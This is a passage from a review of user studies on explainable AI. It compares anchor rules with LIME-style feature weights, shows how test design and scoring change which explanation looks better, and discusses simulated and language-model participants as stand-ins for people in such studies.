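People followed 77% of the wrong recommendations and only 69% of the right ones. Their decisions were right 52% of the time, while accepting every recommendation would have made them right 62.5% of the time. The researchers had deliberately included more mistakes than the stated accuracy implied, so the AI's advice was unusually misleading. People couldn't recognize bad advice, but the figures combine everyone who saw the AI's recommendation, with or without an explanation, so they don't show that anchors or weights made people worse at it. In a later analysis, Cau and Spano found that people with counterfactuals were more inclined to follow the AI when it was right, and they report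 no such pattern for rules or weights.

Someone deciding on a loan could also easily misread the anchor display by taking a rule precision of 97% to mean that the recommendation is correct 97% of the time. An anchor for a wrong recommendation can have a precision just as high. Cau and Spano don't report whether anyone made this mistake. Twelve participants described the rules as useful and easy to understand, and another twelve complained that they were hard to understand or lacked reasoning.

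### Telling people when an explanation doesn't apply

Defenders of anchors can reply that some of these mistakes are easy to prevent. Software can check a rule's conditions against a new case and display a message such as "This rule does not apply here, and the model may predict either outcome." That would stop people from using the rule too widely or expecting the opposite prediction when it doesn't apply. Software can't check a LIME list as simply unless someone first calculates a boundary for it, as Havasi and colleagues proposed.

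No experiment appears to have compared anchors with and without such a message, and the nearest evidence is indirect. The students in the 2018 study abstained often and were usually right when they answered. In VanNostrand and colleagues' loan study, many people successfully checked new applications against ranges of values. In both studies people did the checking themselves, which suggests that they can recognize a boundary if the explanation includes one.

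The message would also have limited use. The average income anchor in the 2018 simulations covered so few cases that the message would appear about nine times in ten. Software that can check a new case against the rule can often run the model on it too, and then the user doesn't need to predict anything. Printing a note with the rule that other applicants may also get "repays" might help more, because people could remember it when they reason without the software.

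Another approach is to change the rule so that readers can correctly infer a different prediction when a case fails it. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) proposes explanations that pair a region of inputs with a region of outputs and aim to describe "when and only when" the model behaves in a certain way. If a lender's rule had this property, a reader could correctly expect "defaults" for anyone who failed it. Such a rule would probably have to be longer than an ordinary anchor whenever several sets of conditions lead to the same prediction, because it would need to include them all.

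None of these changes would stop people from inferring that the features in a rule are the most important ones. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubt that warnings are enough to prevent such mistakes, because an explanation leaves out too many things to list. They propose adding a second explanation that supplies the missing information people are most likely to guess wrong. For example, if feature weights show that cholesterol contributes most to someone's predicted risk of a heart attack, the person may wrongly conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would reverse the prediction. A counterfactual could show that a small drop in blood pressure combined with more exercise would reverse it. The weights would keep the person from thinking that blood pressure and exercise matter most.

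To choose a pair, they compare the information in the two explanations. If H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation and I(X;Y) is the amount it shares with the first, the gain from adding it is

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y).

They want a large gain but also some overlap, so that readers can connect the two explanations. By this standard, they consider decision rules and counterfactuals a poor pair, because both describe which feature values determine the output. That may be true of the rules they list, which approximate a whole model, but it is less convincing for anchors. An anchor describes changes that leave the prediction the same. Someone with only the "bittersweet" rule wasn't told which changes would reverse the prediction, which is what a counterfactual describes.

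The proposal is a framework and leaves experiments with users to future work. Hase and Bansal partly tested the general idea with their Composite method, which combined four explanations, and it didn't clearly help people on either tabular data or text. A carefully chosen pair would be easier to absorb than four explanations, but it would still be more to read than one, and people in these experiments already overlooked much of the information in a single explanation.

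## How the design of a test affects which explanation wins

The design of a test affects how much a misread rule or a misapplied weight lowers a person's score. When a rule doesn't apply to a case, some tests let the person answer "I don't know" with little penalty, while others force a guess. The main comparisons of rules and weights differ in this and several other ways, so they could reach opposite results even if people understood the explanations equally well in all of them.

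In the table, 2018 refers to the Anchors study, 2020 to Hase and Bansal's, 2025 to Delaunay's, and 2026 to the one by Kaufman and colleagues.

| Design choice | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Allowed | Not allowed | No new cases to predict | No new cases to predict |
| Main score | Share right among answered cases | Change in share right among all cases | Match between ticked features and explanation | Right answers about decision, strongest feature and direction |
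| Unexplained baseline | Ten predictions, always first | Same examples, first without explanations | Separate group | None |
| Balanced by model correctness | No | Yes | No | No |
| Test cases | New | New, or edited versions of explained cases | The explained cases | The explained cases |
| Explanation while answering | Not stated | Remembered in the forward test, visible in the counterfactual test | Shown at the same step | Visible |
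| Explanations per person | One or two per dataset, selection not stated | 16, or up to 32 in the counterfactual test | Four, one per predicted category | Seven, chosen to compare men and women |
| Users | 26 machine learning students | 29 students with some computing or statistics | 280 members of the public | 438 people, mostly beginners or less |
| Higher score | Anchors on precision, LIME on total right answers | LIME on tabular data, within the range of chance | Rules | LIME's layout |

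### One rule, scored several ways

If a narrow rule for the lender's model covers 20% of applicants with 97% precision, then out of 1,000 applicants it applies to 200 and correctly predicts the model's output for 194 of them. We assume that people without the rule guess the output correctly 60% of the time.

If the test allows abstention and people answer only the 200 cases in 1,000 where the rule applies, they get 194 right. Their human precision is 97%, which makes the rule look excellent. If they must answer every case, they guess on the other 800 and get 60% of those right, which adds 480 correct answers. Their accuracy is then 67.4%, only 7.4 points better than guessing on every case. In a test with 32 questions, that is between two and three more right answers.

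If c is the rule's coverage, p its precision and g the accuracy of guessing, then under forced choice

accuracy = c × p + (1 − c) × g,

and the gain over guessing is c × (p − g). Even a perfect rule with 20% coverage could add no more than 8 points here. The gain shrinks further if the rule covers the obvious cases. If people already guessed right on 90% of the applicants it covers, it would add 0.20 × (0.97 − 0.90), or 1.4 points, which is less than half a question in 32. Few studies could tell that from zero.

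Now suppose that other people get a list of weights, apply it to every applicant and are right 75% of the time.

| Scoring, per 1,000 applicants | Rule | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on answered cases | 97% | 75% |
| Accuracy when everyone must answer | 67.4% | 75% |
| Abstention allowed, a wrong answer costs 1 point | 188 | 500 |
| Abstention allowed, a wrong answer costs 5 points | 164 | −500 |

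With the same explanations, the rule leads by 22 points on the first line and trails by almost 8 on the second. If wrong answers are penalized, the rule overtakes the weights once the penalty is more than about 2.3 times the reward for a right answer. Letting people skip cases therefore favors rules only if skipped cases are left out of the score or mistakes are penalized heavily. When people must answer every case, weights have the advantage as long as they lead to better predictions than guessing where the rule doesn't give an answer.

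### What people fall back on

Under forced choice, 480 of the rule users' 674 right answers come from guessing. A comparison group that sees no explanations is needed to measure how good that guessing is, especially for narrow rules, which leave more cases to guess. Without one, a reader might credit the rule with all 67.4%. Kaufman and colleagues had no such group, so readers can use their scores to rank the six displays, but not to tell whether any of them was better than just seeing the model's recommendation.

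Balancing cases by whether the model was right also affects how accurately people guess its output. Suppose the model is right 83% of the time, like the 2020 income model, and people with the rule know exactly who will repay. If they use that knowledge to guess for the other 800 applicants, their overall accuracy is about 86% on a random sample but only about 59% on a balanced one. People who always follow the weights don't use this knowledge, so their accuracy falls less.

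Balancing can also reduce a rule's coverage. If the model is right about 95% of the applicants the rule covers, a balanced sample contains fewer of them, and coverage drops from 20% to about 14%. A rule that describes typical applicants will therefore look less useful in a balanced test than in ordinary work.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the model's outputs, which changes how well people score if they expect the opposite prediction whenever a rule doesn't apply. If the model predicts "repays" for 600 of the 1,000 applicants, someone who makes this mistake with the narrow rule gets 588 right, slightly worse than guessing without the rule. With 500 applicants of each kind, the same person gets 688 right and outscores a careful reader whose guesses are right 60% of the time. A balanced test can therefore reward a reasoning error that would lower accuracy elsewhere.

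### Which cases and how many explanations

Testing people on the same case that was explained favors whichever type of explanation states the answer, which helps explain why rules led in 2025 and weights in 2026. Testing them on different cases requires them to generalize. This puts weights at a disadvantage, because it is unclear which other cases they apply to. If people must choose an answer every time, rules are also at a disadvantage, because each one covers a narrow set of cases.

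A rule is more likely to apply to edited versions of the explained case than to unrelated cases. Suppose each applicant has 12 features, the rule uses two of them, and software changes one, two or three features at random with equal probability. About 69% of the edits would leave both of the rule's features unchanged, so the rule would still apply, whereas it covers 20% of new applicants. Hase and Bansal required half the edits to change the prediction, which would lower the 69% figure because most edits that change the prediction must produce cases that no longer meet a precise rule's conditions. Still, the rule's wider coverage of edited cases is one reason to expect anchors to do better in counterfactual tests than in forward tests.

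The effect of hiding the explanations probably depends on how many there are. One rule with two conditions is easier to remember than five ranges with signed weights. But when people see 16 explanations, as in the 2020 forward test, they may retain the general impression that weights leave more easily than many separate rules. No study has compared rules and weights both with the explanations visible and with them hidden.

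Showing more explanations should help people more with rules than with weights, provided the rules cover different cases. If the lender showed three rules like the one above, each covering an independent random 20% of applicants, together they would cover 49%. Forced-choice accuracy would rise from 67% to 78%, above the 75% for the weights. Three rules with no overlap would cover 60% and raise accuracy to 82%. Real rules chosen at random often overlap, so the gain would be smaller, which is why choosing rules for coverage made such a difference in the 2018 simulations. Additional weight lists apply to the same cases as the first, and people have to decide which list to trust.

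Training probably helps people use both rules and feature weights. Hase and Bansal required a background in computing or statistics because their explanations involved conditional probabilities and other quantitative ideas. It isn't clear which form's usefulness drops more when the users are beginners. That may depend on whether they can abstain, since a beginner who knows that a rule doesn't apply may still draw the wrong conclusion when required to answer.

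### How many people a comparison needs

Even a well-designed test needs enough participants. Suppose each participant answers 32 yes-or-no questions before seeing explanations and 32 afterward, with accuracy near 70%. Chance alone gives each score a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 32 = 0.00656, or a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the change between them has twice that variance, 0.01313, and a standard deviation of 11.5 points.

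To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two groups' gains, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs

n = 2 × 0.01313 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.06² ≈ 57.2,

or 58 people after rounding up. A difference of 6 points is roughly the gap between LIME and anchors on tabular data in 2020, when the groups had three or four people. The standard error of 6.3 points calculated earlier for that gap means that the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points. The 2018 groups had 13 students and ten questions per round. If every student had answered every question, with accuracy near 70%, they could have detected a difference of about 16 points in a single round.

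The estimate of 58 assumes that everyone in a group benefits equally. If people's true gains varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the number would rise to 101. The variation can be larger. In an experiment on furniture prices by Chen and colleagues, the scores of 20 people with LIME had a standard deviation of about 28 points, when chance alone would have produced 12. Many had learned to use the explanation and others had not.

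Asking the same questions before and after the explanations reduces the number of people needed, because a question that is hard before is often hard afterward. If the errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, 29 people per group would be enough. Hase and Bansal repeated their questions, but they note that each additional person adds less information when everyone gets the same cases.

The online studies had more people. Meza Martínez's rounds had about 60 per group, close to the estimate, although their sensitivity also depends on the number of questions. Kaufman and colleagues estimated from pilot data that they needed 35 to 68 people per display for a 90% chance of detecting effects on individual questions, and they had about 73.

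### Ratings instead of predictions

Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier than testing what they can predict with it. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) did both with 127 people. An app predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on their weight, their sex, how many units they drank, their drinking time and whether they had eaten. Participants predicted the app's answer for 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each. Then they predicted its answer for 40 new cases without feedback.

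During the first 40 cases, one group received counterfactual explanations (for example, John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four). Another group received causal explanations (for example, John was over the limit because he drank four units). A control group learned only that John was over the limit. The accuracy figures below combine both sets of cases.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
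|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Causal explanations came second in accuracy but last in satisfaction and trust. A designer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that giving no explanation is better than giving a causal one. The evidence for that reversal is weak, since the causal and control groups didn't differ significantly on any of the three measures. Ratings and accuracy differ more clearly when counterfactual and causal explanations are compared. People rated counterfactuals much higher, by 0.76 standard deviations for satisfaction and 0.88 for trust, yet predicted only 2.2 points better with them (p = .245).

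The two may still have differed in usefulness. Individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 or 9 points, so detecting a 2.2-point difference with 80% probability would take about 235 people per group. Warren and colleagues had groups of 41 and 43, and had planned for a medium-sized effect, which is larger than the gap in accuracy they found.

Participants could answer "don't know", but the score was the share of correct answers, so abstaining earned no more than a mistake. The option would have given narrow rules no advantage. People also predicted better when asked about sex or whether the person had eaten than when asked about weight, units or time, and practice improved only their answers about the first two. A dataset of mostly yes-or-no facts may therefore make any explanation look easier to learn from.

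Other studies found that people judge their own understanding poorly. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, how well people thought they understood had a correlation of 0.33 with how well they scored. In a pilot study for *LIMEtree* (2020), a method that explains several predicted categories together, every participant called LIME's image explanations easy or very easy to use, but they answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree. Ratings are still useful to a company choosing a display, because they measure whether people will want to use it.

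### Training a program to screen designs

Researchers often skip user tests. Warren and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Keane and others of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. In that review, 21% of the papers included a test with users, and about 7% tested the specific properties claimed for the method. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) cites similar percentages but describes the 7% as papers that compared different counterfactual methods. Either way, direct comparisons were rare. Warren and colleagues add that many existing user studies had too few participants or test questions, and some had no control group.

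Chen and colleagues designed SimEvals to help researchers decide which explanations deserve a study with people. A SimEval works in three steps:

1. The researcher creates practice items containing what a participant would see, such as a loan application and its explanation, along with the correct answer to the study's question.
2. A program, usually a neural network, learns to answer the question from those items.
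3. The researcher tests the program on new items.

The researcher repeats this for each type of explanation. If the program can't learn to answer the question from an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, so there is little point in testing it on people.

Besides comparing their program with the 2020 results, Chen and colleagues recruited people for two new tasks. They tested each explanation with 20 people, who each answered 15 questions. In the first task, people saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and judged whether the model's price would rise if the length increased. In the second, they judged whether a model's training data contained an error that replaced some people's ages with an average. The explanations included GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

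| Explanation | Furniture, program | Furniture, people | Data error, program | Data error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The program correctly identified which explanations helped people, and these differed by task. Only LIME helped with furniture, while SHAP and GAM helped find the data error. The program's smaller differences didn't always match people's. On furniture, it did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, whereas people did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such small differences and against using the program's accuracy to predict people's.

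Neither new task included anchors, so the only human check on SimEvals' ranking of LIME above anchors is the 2020 result, which could be due to chance. SimEvals has detected differences of around 20 points between explanations, but the difference between rules and weights may be much smaller.

The program also lacks the human limitations that are most important to measure when comparing rules and weights. It adds five numbers as easily as it checks one condition, doesn't get tired and has no prior beliefs about loans. In pilot studies, Chen and colleagues found that people struggled with three or more features, so the furniture task used only two. The pilots also showed that a fuller definition of the importance scores misled people, which a simulation couldn't have revealed because the program doesn't read instructions. Several people took the definition as a recommended strategy and assumed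 that a positive score for length meant that a longer item would cost more. The researchers shortened the instructions for the final study.

### Language models as participants

A language model can read the instructions, so it might imitate more of what people do. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) had seven language models repeat an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne on counterfactual and causal explanations. The two best models reproduced six of the experiment's nine statistical conclusions. All seven did best on the prediction task and worst on questions about confidence. The weakness on confidence is a serious problem for research on rules and weights, where it matters whether people know when they are wrong.

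Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies, including the one by Warren and colleagues. They asked only whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did. A model can score much higher than people and still get the order right if its advantage is similar for every explanation. Let H be people's average score with an explanation and e the amount by which the model's average exceeds it. The order of two explanations is safe if

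|e₁ − e₂| < |H₁ − H₂|.

Suppose people score 76% with rules and 70% with weights. If a language model scored 10 points higher than people with rules and 18 points higher with weights, it would get 86% and 88%, so weights would win instead of rules. This is a realistic risk, because a language model that adds accurately would gain most where people find the arithmetic hardest.

For the alcohol study, Kenny and colleagues replaced the original data with invented data and unnamed features, since the models had probably seen the alcohol formula in training. Eight of the 14 models put counterfactual, causal and no explanation in the same order as people did. If each model had chosen one of the six possible orders at random, only two or three would have matched. But the order for people is partly uncertain, because only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanation was significant.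 A model that placed causal explanations differently might have been just as accurate a stand-in for people.

Agreement was less reliable in a study where healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model's training data, and two of the 14 models' rankings tended to be the reverse of people's. One of the dashboards in that study combined feature weights with decision rules, so it couldn't have separated their effects. None of the five studies compared rules with weights directly. More capable models weren't consistently better stand-ins for people. GPT-5 mini had the highest average agreement across the studies (0.88, where 1 is a perfect match), ahead of GPT-5.5 (0.71) and Claude 4.8 Opus (0.61).

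Text classification caused a different problem. The models did so well without explanations that adding them could barely improve the models' answers. Poché and colleagues found much the same when language models largely solved the original task themselves. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the models to narrow down a set of clearly different explanations before testing people, rather than to replace human participants.

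Other researchers ask language models to rate explanations. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, had GPT-5.4 rate LIME, SHAP and three other methods from the viewpoints of a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. Its ratings correlated at 0.693 with those of 48 people, who judged six explanations of a single case. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared 14 models with 216 people. Some models ranked explanations in a moderately similar order to people, but people disagreed with each other much more than the models did. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o couldn't accurately simulate 30 people's preferences about writing.

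Even a perfect imitation of human ratings would share their weaknesses. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues looked at GPT-5.4's ratings of how faithfully LIME and SHAP explanations reflected the model being explained. They compared these ratings with a direct check, which removed the features listed as most important and measured how much the model's output changed. The correlation was −0.127, so explanations that did better on the check did not tend to get higher ratings.
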